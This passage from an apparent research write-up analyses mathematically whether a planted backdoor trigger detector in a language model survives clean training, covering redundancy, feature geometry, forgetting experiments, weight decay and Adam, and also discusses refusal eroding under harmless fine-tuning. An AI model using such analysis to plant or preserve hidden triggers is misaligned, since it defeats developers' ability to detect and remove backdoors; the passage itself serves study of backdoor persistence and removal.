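The matrix $A$ converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities. The first term in the brackets is the point's own influence, and the sum is the influence of all the other examples. Once the network predicts the neighbours well, their error signals shrink, and the point's own label has more influence on its prediction than they do.

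A planted document resembles a mislabelled point, since it is an English text with the "wrong" continuation. Clean training data no longer includes it, so the first term, which restored the planted continuation, disappears. Only the neighbours' influence remains, and it pulls the triggered input towards ordinary behaviour more strongly the more similar that input is to ordinary text under the kernel. A detector would suffer less from this if it gave triggered text a very different internal representation.

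### Why gradual damage can look sudden

A detector with a threshold can lose much of its response before its trigger success rate drops noticeably. Suppose that the average response to the trigger is 1, the threshold is 0.5, and the response varies with the surrounding text according to a Gaussian distribution. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the detector misses about 3 triggered inputs in 10 million. At 0.25 it misses 2.3%, and at 0.5 it misses 16%. The increase from 0.1 to 0.25 would be hard to see in a test on 1,000 documents with a few dozen failures from other causes.

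The pattern is even sharper when the average response declines steadily. With the standard deviation fixed at 0.1, the share of triggered inputs that the detector catches changes as follows.

| Average response | Share detected |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 99.99997% |
| 0.8 | 99.9% |
| 0.7 | 97.7% |
| 0.6 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 16% |
| 0.3 | 2.3% |

If each training step reduces the detector's response by 2.4 millionths of its original size, the detector still catches 97.7% of triggers after 123,000 steps but only 2.3% after 287,000, even though its response falls at the same rate throughout. A high trigger success rate partway through clean training is therefore a poor guide to how close the detector is to failing, unless someone also measures the size of its response.

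### Spreading the detector over many neurons

Gaperon's detector is spread over many attention heads, which should help it withstand random damage. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how a network can detect combinations of features using shared neurons. The construction in the paper demonstrates both the strength and the limit of redundancy.

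The simplest neuron that detects two features together adds them up, subtracts 1, and sets negative results to zero. It gives 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. With one such neuron for each pair, 1,000 features would need nearly 500,000 neurons. Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, so that it responds when any two in its subset are present. The next layer detects a particular pair by averaging all the neurons connected to both features. Other features disturb some of these neurons but rarely many at once, and the error shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of neurons in the layer. The same scheme works for longer combinations. A neuron that detects three features together subtracts 2 instead of 1, and is a reasonable model of part of a detector for a three-word phrase.

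Hänni and colleagues studied errors from other active features, but averaging reduces errors from training damage in the same way. Suppose training damage gives each neuron's response an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. A single neuron would miss the trigger 16% of the time. The average of 100 neurons would have a standard deviation of 0.05, so the threshold would be ten standard deviations below the expected response and a miss would be practically impossible.

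Real errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because the neurons read from the same earlier layers and the same updates change all of them. If each pair of errors has a correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average over $n$ neurons is

$$\sigma^2\Big(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\Big)$$

With $\sigma=0.5$ and a correlation of only 0.1, the standard deviation of the average is 0.165 for 100 neurons and 0.158 for 10,000, so the extra 9,900 neurons reduce it by only about 4%.

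A shift shared by all the neurons is worse than scattered damage. Suppose the detection threshold is 0.5, and a change in the embeddings of the trigger's tokens lowers every neuron's average response to 0.4. A single neuron with a standard deviation of 0.5 still detects the trigger 42% of the time, because its response varies randomly and often exceeds the threshold. The average of 100 independent neurons detects it only 2.3% of the time, because averaging reduces the random variation but not the shift. A highly redundant detector should therefore work almost perfectly under scattered damage but fail abruptly under a shared shift.

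Networks can also correct errors between layers. Without such correction, the errors in Hänni and colleagues' construction could grow exponentially with depth, so they insert layers that round each value towards the nearest whole number. For values between 0 and 1, the rounding function is

$$\mathrm{round}(x)=3\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac13)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac23)\big]$$

The rounding layer turns anything below 1/3 into 0 and anything from 2/3 to 1 into 1. If a detector's response fell from 1 to 0.7, later layers would still receive a 1. Between 2/3 and 1/3, the output falls three times as fast as the input. Rounding would also shield the detector from corrections, because when ordinary inputs cause false responses below 1/3, the rounding layer outputs 0 and passes back no gradient.

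It is uncertain whether trained language models correct errors in this way. Hänni and colleagues point to experiments on GPT-2 small, an early language model, in which changes to the activations hardly affected the output until they were large enough. They call this weak evidence for error correction. Their proofs also assume that each feature is either present or absent and that few are present at once, and they designed most of the weights themselves.

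One of their results is that a wide enough untrained layer, with random weights, already contains a direction for every pair of features from which a later layer could read whether both are present. By the same reasoning, the activations might still carry enough information to identify a trigger after its detector has failed. This would fit the old finding that networks often relearn "forgotten" tasks very quickly.

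### Does near-orthogonality protect the detector?

The calculations so far assume that small overlaps stay small, but Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that they grow. They study refusal, the trained tendency of chat models to turn down harmful requests, which often weakens when someone fine-tunes the model on harmless data. Like a dormant detector, refusal is used little or not at all during such training.

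The usual argument that refusal will survive training is that a random update barely changes the weights along the few directions refusal depends on. If there are $d$ such directions in a space of $n$ weights, an average share $d/n$ of the update's squared length lies in them. For 100 directions and a billion weights, that share is one ten-millionth. Springer and colleagues accept this calculation for random updates but say that real updates bend towards the sensitive directions as training proceeds.

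They start from a model that already performs the skill as well as it can. At that point the gradient of the skill's own loss is zero, so the dot-product formula predicts no change at all. Damage first appears at second order, as

$$\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta$$

where $\Delta\theta$ is the total change in the weights. The matrix $F$ is the Fisher information, which measures how strongly small weight changes alter the model's output probabilities on inputs that call for the skill. An appendix relaxes the starting assumption to a lower bound of the same form. The argument then needs three conditions. First, $F$ must be large in only a few directions. The fine-tuning gradient must at first be almost at right angles to these directions, with an overlap of at most $\varepsilon$. Finally, the curvature of the fine-tuning loss must turn the path towards them with a strength of at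 least $\gamma$.

For training time $\tau$ and very small steps, the path of the weights is

$$\theta(\tau)-\theta(0)=-\tau\,\nabla L+\frac{\tau^2}{2}H\,\nabla L+O(\tau^3)$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss. The first term hardly touches the sensitive directions. The second describes how the gradient changes as the weights move, and it carries the model into them by a distance that grows as $\tau^2$. Since damage grows as the square of that distance, it grows as $\tau^4$. Doubling the training time multiplies it by 16, compared with 4 when the gradient overlaps with the sensitive directions from the start.

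An example with two weights shows the mechanism. Let the fine-tuning loss be $-\alpha+\alpha\beta$, with both weights starting at zero, and let the skill depend only on $\beta$. At the start, $\beta$ gets no gradient because $\alpha$ is zero. Training raises $\alpha$ to about $\tau$. Once $\alpha$ is above zero, lowering $\beta$ reduces the loss, so $\beta$ falls to about $-\tau^2/2$. If the skill's loss is $\beta^2/2$, the damage is about $\tau^4/8$.

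Something similar could easily happen to a trigger detector. An active feature may start at right angles to the trigger's direction in some layer, but training also changes earlier layers, which may rotate the feature until the two overlap. The detector would then receive updates that it did not receive at first. Measuring the overlap only before clean training would miss this.

The fourth-power law is less well supported, because the formula for the damage leaves out terms of order $\tau^3$, which can be larger than $\tau^4$ when $\tau$ is small. At $\tau=0.1$, for instance, $\tau^3$ is ten times $\tau^4$. Springer and colleagues carry these cubic terms through the proof and then drop them.

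A small change to the two-weight example shows why that matters. Let the skill's loss be $\tfrac12(\beta+\alpha^2/2)^2$ instead of $\tfrac12\beta^2$. At the starting point, the skill is still sensitive only to $\beta$, and all three conditions still hold. Training still moves $\alpha$ to about $\tau$ and $\beta$ to about $-\tau^2/2$, but the two changes now cancel inside the brackets, leaving damage of only about $\tau^8/128$. The training path curves, but the region where the skill survives curves with it. The appendix allows the sensitive directions to rotate during training, but its proof contains the same cubic remainder. So curvature can carry training into directions that it first avoided, but the stated conditions do not guarantee damage that grows as the fourth power of training time.

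The experiments do not test the law either. Springer and colleagues did not measure $\gamma$, which they say would take too much computation, or track damage over time to see whether it followed a fourth power. They examined the Fisher information for refusal, using gradients from 100 safe responses compressed into 4,096 dimensions, and found a few large values followed by a steep drop. But with one gradient per response, at most 100 of the 4,096 values can be above zero, so the method partly guarantees a concentrated result.

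They also fine-tuned two small chat models on seven datasets and used another model to rate the harmfulness of the chat models' answers to 520 harmful requests, from 1 to 5. These are some of the results when training updated all the weights.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| 100 school maths problems | 3.42 | 1.38 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 |
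| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 |
| 100 openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 |

To predict the damage, the researchers computed an overlap score from the final weight changes and the Fisher information. The score generally separated the harmful datasets from the harmless ones, with one exception. It did not work well with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the original weights. With LoRA, LLaMA's harmfulness after training on maths problems or dialogue summaries was 1.10, no higher than before, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that degradation is unavoidable. Because the score uses the total weight change at the end of training, it can't show whether the overlap was there at the first step or developed later through curvature.

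It is also unclear whether refusal starts out in a sharply curved region. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that the Fisher information for safety was concentrated in fewer directions than for general usefulness, which fits the first condition. But safety training had made the safety Fisher information smaller and flatter overall, and it became sharp again during harmless fine-tuning, mainly in the feed-forward layers near the output. If that pattern is general, fine-tuning creates some of the fragility that Springer and colleagues assume is there from the start.

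The most informative result is how quickly the damage happened. The maths run used 100 problems once each, in batches of four, so it made about 25 updates. At 2.4 millionths per step, 25 steps in the same direction would have changed a detector's response by 0.006%. Qwen lost much of its refusal in that time, so its updates must have been much larger or overlapped far more with refusal than random directions would. One possible reason is that every example shows the model doing what the user asked, which pushes against refusal at each step. There is no similarly obvious reason why training on ordinary text would push against a detector for three Latin words.

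## Does more overlap with active features mean more forgetting?

So far, the damage to a detector has come mostly from updates to weights that it uses. A detector can also fail because the features around it move, as a simple example with three features in a plane shows.

### Three features in a plane

The tied ReLU network from the false-alarm example can store three features in two dimensions if their directions have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart. Elhage and colleagues give this triangle as the best arrangement for three features that are equally important and equally rare. Each pair of directions has an overlap of −0.5, so a feature that occurs alone makes the other two outputs negative. The ReLU sets them to zero, and the network recovers the feature exactly.

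Suppose one of the three features is the trigger $t$, and training continues on data that contains only the other two, $a$ and $b$. They occur at full strength, sometimes alone and sometimes together, and the biases stay at zero. When $a$ and $b$ occur together, each reduces the other's output from 1 to 0.5. Training corrects this by moving both directions along $a+b$, directly away from $t$, while inputs with only one feature pull the lengths of $a$ and $b$ back to 1. Training ends with $a$ and $b$ at right angles, where both kinds of input have zero loss.

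The trigger's output is zero on all of these inputs, so $t$ gets no gradient and doesn't move. But $a$ and $b$ have each turned 15 degrees further from $t$, so their overlaps with it have gone from −0.5 to −0.71.

| Input | Trigger's output before | Trigger's output after |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger alone | 1 | 1 |
| Trigger with one active feature | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Trigger with both active features | 0 | 0 |

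A test with the trigger alone would show no change. But a real trigger, such as Gaperon's French phrase, usually appears in text that activates many other features. If later layers need an output of 0.4, the detector in this example now fails when a single other feature is active, even though the detector's own weights have not changed.

The trigger was undetectable from the start when both active features were present. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* explains that the three original directions add up to zero, so the network cannot distinguish this input from an empty one.

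In Elhage and colleagues' experiments, features that occur together settled at right angles when there was room and side by side when there wasn't. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a similar network to compress a record of which of 10,000 common words appear in a stretch of Wikipedia text. Related words overlapped positively, so "December" helped the network recover "Christmas". The words clustered by meaning when the network had 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when training included weight decay.

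Part of the reason is that weight decay penalises total squared weight, which is smaller when features share directions. Storing $d$ features separately, each with length 1, takes a total squared weight of about $d$. If the features are correlated enough to fit into $m$ shared directions, the total is only $m$.

Bunching of this kind would be worse for the trigger than having $a$ and $b$ at right angles. If they were only 60 degrees apart, with the trigger still opposite them, each would have an overlap of −0.87 with the trigger. When the trigger was present with one of them, its output would be 0.13.

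### Three ways to lose a feature

The allocated capacity defined earlier measures this crowding. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, prove that the capacities of all features sum to at most the number of dimensions, so each capacity can be read as a fraction of a dimension. In the original triangle, each feature has a capacity of 2/3, which uses up both dimensions. After $a$ and $b$ have turned, they still have 2/3 each, but the trigger has only 1/2, so neither of them gained the sixth of a dimension that the trigger lost.

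Scherlis and colleagues also work out how a network should divide its capacity among features. At the optimum, a little more capacity would reduce the loss equally for every feature that shares a dimension, and a feature for which it would reduce the loss less gets no capacity. More capacity for a trigger that never occurs would not reduce the loss at all, but training in the triangle still leaves the trigger half a dimension, because the loss reaches zero once $a$ and $b$ are at right angles. A theory of the best allocation is therefore of little use for predicting how much of a dormant feature will remain after gradient descent.

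Capacity depends on a feature's length and on how much the other features lean towards it. Write $R$ for the length of $\phi_i$, and $S$ for the sum of the squared projections of all other features onto its direction. The definition then becomes

$$C_i=\frac{R^2}{R^2+S}$$

Masip and colleagues distinguish two ways of losing capacity. Features can rotate towards each other, which increases their overlap and raises $S$, or a feature can fade, which reduces $R$. If a feature has length 1 and $S$ is 0.25, its capacity is 0.8, and if it fades to half that length, its capacity falls to 0.5. A feature at right angles to all the others keeps a capacity of 1 as it fades, until it disappears.

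A network can also misread a feature whose capacity is intact. If the feature rotates or changes length and the network's readout doesn't adjust to match, the readout gives the wrong value for the feature. Masip and colleagues call this readout misalignment. It is the mildest kind of forgetting, because a newly fitted readout can recover the feature completely.

They say that later layers cannot repair a loss of capacity, which is true when those layers read the features linearly but too strong in general. In the triangle, each feature has a capacity of only 2/3, yet a ReLU recovers any one of them perfectly when it occurs alone.

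### The feature-reader model

To find out when these changes happen, Masip and colleagues analysed a model with a single reader $r$ that adds up what it reads from all the features:

$$\hat y(x)=r\cdot\sum_i f_i(x)\,\phi_i$$

Training adjusts both the reader and the feature directions to reduce half the squared error between $\hat y$ and the correct answer $y$. The average update in one step is

$$\Delta\phi_i=-\eta\,g_i\,r,\qquad \Delta r=-\eta\sum_i g_i\,\phi_i$$

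with

$$g_i=\sum_j (r\cdot\phi_j)\,Q_{ij}-\beta_i$$

Here $Q_{ij}$ is the average of $f_i f_j$, which measures how often two features are active together. The contribution $\beta_i$ is the average of $y f_i$, which measures how well feature $i$ predicts the answer. $g_i$ is the average of the product of the prediction error and the strength of feature $i$. If the output tends to be too high when the feature is present, $g_i$ is positive, and training moves the feature away from the reader.

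In the best case, feature $i$ never occurs in the new data, so $g_i$ is zero. Without weight decay, the guarantee mentioned earlier then holds, and the feature stays exactly as it was, however much it overlaps with active features.

In the worst case, the feature occurs in the new data, often together with others that the reader relies on, but its relation to the answer has changed. For example, it might have predicted a high answer before and predict a low one now. Then $g_i$ is large, and training moves the feature far from where it works for the old task.

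A feature can also be forgotten if it still occurs but is no longer useful. Suppose a feature has length 1 and the old task's reader points along it, so the reader's output is 1. A new task has a reader of length 1 that overlaps with the feature by 0.5, but the feature is useless for this task. If we hold the new reader fixed and ignore the other features, training pushes the feature away from the new reader until their overlap is zero. The feature's length falls to 0.87 and the old reader's output falls to 0.75. Fading accounts for 0.13 of the lost output and misalignment for 0.12.

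When there are several readers, training pushes a useless but active feature out of every direction that any of them reads. In a space of $m$ dimensions, $p$ readers can leave as few as $m-p$ dimensions that none of them reads, and what remains of the feature ends up there. A layer of a language model has thousands of readers, since every neuron and attention head in later layers is one.

### Five tasks in 20 dimensions

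Masip and colleagues tested these predictions by training the model on five synthetic tasks, one after another. The model had to fit 80 features into 20 dimensions, with five readers for each task. Each feature was present in about 10% of the inputs that could contain it. In some runs, all 80 features occurred in every task, but each task's answers depended only on its own subset. In others, each task's data contained only the features it used.

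Forgetting was by far the greatest in runs where the tasks shared features. Old features weakened, overlapped more with others, and became less aligned with their readers, and all three effects worsened as the number of readers grew. When the tasks shared no features, the one-layer model had almost no forgetting.

The features' directions overlapped heavily in those runs. Capacities in 20 dimensions add up to at most 20, so 80 features have at most a quarter of a dimension each on average. Forgetting depended on whether the old features were active in the new data. If overlap alone caused it, this model should have forgotten a great deal.

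In further runs, the researchers varied how many features the tasks shared and how well their uses of those features agreed. They measured forgetting as the fraction of an old task's performance that was lost, first with the task's original readers and then with new readers fitted to the changed features.

| Features in common | Agreement between their uses | Forgetting, original readers | Forgetting, new readers |
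|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Half | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| All | Opposite | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| All | Identical | 0.21 | About 0 |

With all features shared, the original readers did worst, at 0.36, when agreement was halfway between opposite and identical, which made the old features mostly useless to the new task. A feature whose role is reversed is still of some use to the new task, which favors keeping it.

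In the last row of the table, the new tasks used every feature exactly as the old ones had, but training made the features about 44% longer, so the original readers, which were adjusted to the old lengths, overshot. A stronger response to its trigger would not harm a detector with a threshold, but stronger active features that overlap with it might cause false alarms. In the earlier example with a threshold of 0.5 and overlaps of 0.1, a false alarm required six active features at full strength. If each grew by 44%, four would be enough.

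The runs without common features also leave out the problem in the triangle. Masip and colleagues tested each old task on inputs that contained only that task's features. Features from later tasks may have moved anywhere by then, but they were inactive during the test. A triggered document, by contrast, contains both the trigger and the features that clean training has been moving.

The model's equations show how much this matters for a detector with its own fixed read direction $r_T$. An active feature spills $r_T\cdot\phi_i$ into the detector, and one step changes this by

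$$\Delta(r_T\cdot\phi_i)=-\eta\,g_i\,(r_T\cdot r)$$

where $r$ is the reader now in training. The change depends on the overlap between two readers, not between the trigger's feature and the active one. If the detector's read direction is at right angles to every reader in use, its neighbours can move without changing what they spill into it. In the triangle this was impossible, because each feature's direction was also its reader.

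### Why depth removes the guarantee

When Masip and colleagues added more layers before the readers, tasks that shared features lost nearly all their capacity. Some forgetting appeared even when the tasks shared no features. In these runs, capacity fell only a little and the features grew longer, so the forgetting probably occurred, again, because the readers didn't match the features' new lengths. The added layers were purely linear, so ReLU gates and other nonlinear effects can't explain it.

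Two layers are enough to see where the protection goes. Let the first layer give feature $i$ the direction $\psi_i$, and let a second layer multiply this by a matrix $V$, so that $\phi_i=V\psi_i$. An update to $V$ changes the trigger's final direction by

$$\Delta\phi_T=-\eta\Big(\sum_i g_i\,(\psi_i\cdot\psi_T)\Big)r$$

In the one-layer model, this change was exactly zero because each feature had its own input slot, so an absent feature did not overlap with the active ones where the weights were applied. The second layer receives features that the first layer has compressed, so they overlap. Training on each active feature therefore changes the absent trigger's detector in proportion to that overlap, as in the single-layer formula for gradient interference.

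Most layers in a deep network are in the same position as the second layer. Masip and colleagues suspect that fading is the more common damage in these layers, because any single layer can shorten a feature, whereas preserving its direction takes all the earlier layers together.

The change can also strengthen the absent feature, depending on the signs of $g_i$ and the overlaps. There is some evidence for this in language models. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes work by Minegishi and colleagues (2026) on why fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. They argue that strengthening one feature also strengthens those that overlap with it. In five models, features in training data that led to bad behaviour were closer to harmful features than those in data that didn't lead to it. They also removed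 the half of a mixture of secure and insecure code examples that was closest to features for toxic text. Bad answers from a small Gemma model fell from 87 to 57, a larger drop than after removing the same number of examples at random.

That result concerns harmful features in general, not a trigger detector. But the training appears to have strengthened features that the data did not directly require, and the strengthening was greater where there was more overlap.

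### Fading in an image classifier

Masip and colleagues also looked for these effects in a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They trained it on five tasks in sequence, each using two of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and gave each task its own output layer. To identify features, they used a crosscoder, a network that describes the activations of several models with one shared list of features and gives each feature a separate direction in each model. They applied it to the versions of the classifier saved after each task and followed the five most important features for every task.

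Accuracy on each pair of classes fell as training moved on to other pairs. In the last layer before the output, the overlap between features changed little, but important features became longer during their own task and shorter afterwards. Weight decay was off, so it cannot explain the shortening.

To separate fading from misalignment, the researchers built a new output layer for each old task from the features' current directions, weighted by their original importance. If misalignment had been the main problem, the new layers should have restored most of the accuracy. They did so only for the first task, which shared features with the second, and barely helped the others. Fading therefore seems to have caused most of the accuracy loss. In earlier layers, the features gained capacity instead, and at least one kind of feature that had faded near the output, a detector of flat ground, was still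 present in a middle layer.

When all ten classes shared a single output layer, lengths fell less sharply and overlap increased more. In this arrangement, images of new classes also train the scores for old classes, whose correct value on those images is always zero. This adds a term to the equations that pushes features away from the old classes' readers, but only features that are active in the new data. With the usual loss function for classifiers, which language models also use, the push is weak if the network gives the old class a low probability, as in the earlier case of French words on an English page.

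Masip and colleagues call these results preliminary. The network was small, and a crosscoder finds only approximate features. The features they followed also stayed active throughout training, and many seemed to respond to backgrounds such as asphalt or grass, which occur in photographs of almost anything. The classifier is therefore an example of the worst case in their theory, and the fading seen in it is not direct evidence that features absent from the training data, such as a dormant detector's trigger, also fade.

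### Weak features and strong features

Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, asked whether features with more overlap are easier to forget. They made artificial data from known features. A fixed random network turned a list of 50 feature strengths into a signal of 2,000 numbers, and another fixed network assigned the list to one of 25 classes. They then trained a third network, which had to compress each signal into nine or five numbers, depending on the setting, and predict the class from them. It learned tasks one after another, each with its own set of features.

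To measure a feature at any moment, the researchers fed in a signal containing only that feature. The length of the activation gave $R$, and the projections of the other features onto its direction gave $S$, the same two quantities as in the formula for capacity. They then used a method called SINDy to look for an equation that predicted the rate of change of $R$ from $R$, $S$ and the time since the feature first appeared. SINDy starts with a long list of possible terms, here polynomials up to degree 10, and keeps the few that fit best.

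Weak features with high overlap lost the most strength. Overlap made little difference for strong features, and in some cases more overlap went with slightly better retention. Newly learned features were more vulnerable than older ones. Overlap generally increased during training but dipped briefly whenever a new task began. It was also greater when fewer features were active per input, but the extra overlap did not always lead to more forgetting.

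This result may not mean that a strongly planted trigger is safe, because Wasilewski and colleagues trained with replay, mixing stored examples from old tasks into each new batch. Replay repairs an old feature when it weakens, so a strong feature may simply be one that replay maintains well. Clean training never replays the trigger, so it doesn't repair the trigger's detector in this way.

Strength may help a dormant feature less than it helps a replayed one. In the two-layer formula, the change in $\phi_T$ is proportional to the length of $\psi_T$. Doubling that length doubles both the trigger's response and the damage from each update to $V$, so the same fraction of the response is lost. Interference from neighbouring features does not grow with the dormant feature's strength, so a stronger detector should be better protected against changes in those neighbours, but not necessarily against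 changes in earlier layers.

SINDy also selected different terms for the fitted equations in different runs, although the signs of the main effects stayed the same. All features in a run were equally rare, whereas a trigger would be rare among common features. Feature length is also an imperfect measure of retention. When new tasks reversed the features' uses in the runs by Masip and colleagues, the features grew about 44% longer, but newly fitted readers still lost 16% of the old performance.

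### Which case does a dormant detector resemble?

A dormant detector fits neither the best case nor the worst. The complete trigger never occurs, so the feature that represents it is absent, as in the best case. But the layers that compute this feature are in constant use, and in a deep network that is enough to change the feature.

The word fragments in Gaperon's phrase presumably occur in ordinary text, so the detector's input features do receive gradients during clean training. The worst case would apply if ordinary text gave these features new or conflicting uses. If ordinary text keeps using them as before, a better guide is the model's results with identical uses, where the features stayed almost fully readable and only their lengths changed. In that case, ordinary training can maintain the detector's input features even though it never tests the detector's output.

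What remains exposed is the step that combines the parts. If this step has its own reader behind a closed gate, the reader stays fixed while the features it reads may grow, shrink or turn. If it shares a reader with active features, the reader moves too, and the response to the trigger changes by

$$\Delta(r\cdot\phi_T)=-\eta\sum_i g_i\,(\phi_i\cdot\phi_T)$$

from that movement alone. More overlap makes each term larger, but every term also contains $g_i$, the average product of the error and an active feature. If the network already makes the best use of a feature that its reader allows, that average is zero, and the feature causes no steady change however much it overlaps with the trigger.

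In the experiments on forgetting, these averages were large at the start of each task, because Masip and colleagues gave the network new answers to learn and Wasilewski and colleagues gave it new features. Most of them start near zero in clean training on text similar to the original data. A detector with heavy overlap could therefore keep its response through a long run of such training, then lose much of it soon after the text changes subject or language.

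## What do weight decay and Adam do to weights that receive little or no gradient?

Most of the calculations so far assumed plain gradient descent, under which a weight with no gradient stays still and a weight with a tiny gradient hardly moves. Neither is true of AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models. At each step it changes a weight $w$ to

$$w_t=(1-\eta\lambda)\,w_{t-1}-\eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

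The fraction is the Adam step, which depends on recent gradients. The factor $(1-\eta\lambda)$ is weight decay, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) proposed this separation so that decay shrinks every weight by the same proportion, whatever its gradient.

### How fast an unopposed weight shrinks

If the loss gradient for a weight stays at zero, only weight decay changes it. After $n$ steps the weight has fallen to about $e^{-\eta\lambda n}$ of its original size, a half-life of $0.69/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. *Straight to Zero* (2025) gives 0.1 as the typical decay value in language model training. The table compares this value, at a learning rate suited to pre-training, with a gentle fine-tuning run.

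| Learning rate and decay | Lost in 1,000 steps | Half-life of one weight | Half-life of a path through two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3\times10^{-4}$ and 0.1 | 3% | 23,100 steps | 11,600 steps |
| $10^{-5}$ and 0.01 | 0.01% | 6.9 million steps | 3.5 million steps |

A detector's signal passes through both its read direction and its write direction, so weight decay shrinks the signal twice as fast as it shrinks either direction. A long pre-training run could remove a detector that no gradient maintains, but a short fine-tuning run could not.

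Learning rates usually fall during training, and the decay slows with them. Over 100,000 steps at a constant $3\times10^{-4}$, a weight with no gradient opposing the decay keeps 5% of its size. If the learning rate falls linearly to zero, it keeps 22%. Published decay values follow different conventions. Loshchilov and Hutter do not multiply $\lambda$ by the base learning rate, so in their notation a value of 0.1 could remove a tenth of a weight in one step.

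*How to set AdamW's weight decay* (2024) describes the same process as a moving average. A weight trained with AdamW is an average of its past updates, and old updates fade over roughly $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, or 33,000 in the pre-training example. The updates that built a trigger detector fade at the same rate as those that built active features, but active features last because training keeps supplying new updates to replace the old ones.

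### Thresholds and normalisation layers

Many training programs exempt biases and normalisation layers from weight decay, which can determine how a fading detector fails. The earlier single-neuron detector has a threshold of 0.5, and its trigger brings its input to 1. Suppose its read direction decays at the pre-training rate.

| Steps | Input when the trigger is present | Output if the threshold decays too | Output if the threshold stays at 0.5 |
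|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5,000 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| 20,000 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| 23,100 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

If weight decay shrinks both the neuron's input weights and its threshold, the neuron keeps firing on the same inputs, but more weakly. If the threshold stays fixed while the weights decay, the neuron stops firing after one half-life.

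Decay can also make a detector more sensitive. If active features keep the read direction from shrinking while the threshold decays, smaller inputs can activate the neuron. In the earlier false-alarm example, four active features would be enough to activate it, instead of six, once the threshold dropped below 0.4. If the false alarms make the predictions worse, they produce gradients that push the threshold back up.

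A normalisation layer rescales the whole activation to a standard size, so it cancels any shrinkage that affects all features equally. It does little to restore a trigger feature that fades while the active features stay strong, because the size of the whole activation hardly changes.

### The "use it or lose it" argument

These half-lives suggest a simple argument that weight decay should eventually remove a dormant detector. A detector needs weights well above zero, and if those weights don't help reduce the training loss, no gradient opposes their decay. The argument is appealing because it doesn't require knowing what the trigger is.

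Even if a detector shares weights with something useful, as is usually suggested, any part of it stored in separate weights would decay. Suppose a network's layers act as an interpreter, each carrying out the next instruction of an internal program. One instruction checks for the trigger, and different layers may carry it out on different inputs. Training preserves these layers' weights because they all do ordinary work as well. But the instruction itself must also be stored somewhere, and it would decay if the weights storing it had no other use.

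Superposition makes this reply more general, but only within limits. Suppose that training holds a neuron's response to an active feature $a$ at 1, and that the neuron also responds to the trigger $t$ with a strength of 1. Both directions have length 1, and their overlap is 0.3. The gradient maintains only the part of the neuron's read direction that lies along $a$. Weight decay shrinks the rest, so the response to the trigger falls from 1 towards 0.3, the overlap between the two directions.

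With many active features, training can maintain any part of the read direction that lies in the space they span. In superposition, that may well be the whole space, and weight decay then cannot shrink any part of the read direction without changing a response that the loss depends on. For a ReLU neuron, only inputs that bring it above its threshold help maintain the read direction.

The same applies to connections between features. The tiny one-layer language model described earlier had more than 100 virtual weights for every stored parameter, so most of them could not decay separately even if the training data never used them. Weight decay therefore acts more on idle directions (combinations of weight changes that don't change the training loss) than on individual idle weights. A detector loses whatever part of it depends on those directions.

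### Evidence from grokking

The clearest experiments on weight decay removing a working mechanism concern grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns the general rule. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers that add numbers modulo 113. They argue that a memorising circuit and a general circuit compete. Both give the right answers on the training data, but with enough training examples the general circuit produces larger output scores from the same total weight, so weight decay favours it and shrinks the memorising one.

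*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) tracks this replacement in a similar network. The general circuit formed between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. Over the next 4,600 epochs, the network lost its memorised solution, which the paper attributes to weight decay.

Varma and colleagues also reversed the process by taking networks that had learned the general rule from the full dataset and training them further on only part of it. When that part was small enough, accuracy on unseen sums fell from 100% to nearly zero. The strength of the weight decay did not affect the final accuracy. They had predicted this, because the strength does not change which circuit needs less weight.

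This resembles clean training in that removing examples was enough to destroy an ability. But both circuits are active on every training example, so neither is dormant. The general circuit was replaced by a more efficient way of getting the same answers, and on data without the trigger, a trigger detector has no such replacement. Grokking can also happen without weight decay, though more slowly, so decay is probably not the only thing that removes memorising circuits.

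One comparison in language models suggests that weight decay matters little over short runs. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, trained several models on 40 million tokens of Korean and measured how much worse they became at predicting English and code. Switching off weight decay left the damage almost unchanged in a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and its effect in a Pythia model with 410 million was within the variation between random seeds. This fits the half-lives above, but the models lost ordinary abilities, not a dormant trigger detector. Varying weight decay while a planted trigger lay dormant would test the argument and the reply directly, but none of these experiments did so.

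### How Adam enlarges small gradients

Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient $g_t$ and one of the squared gradient:

$$m_t=\beta_1m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t^2$$

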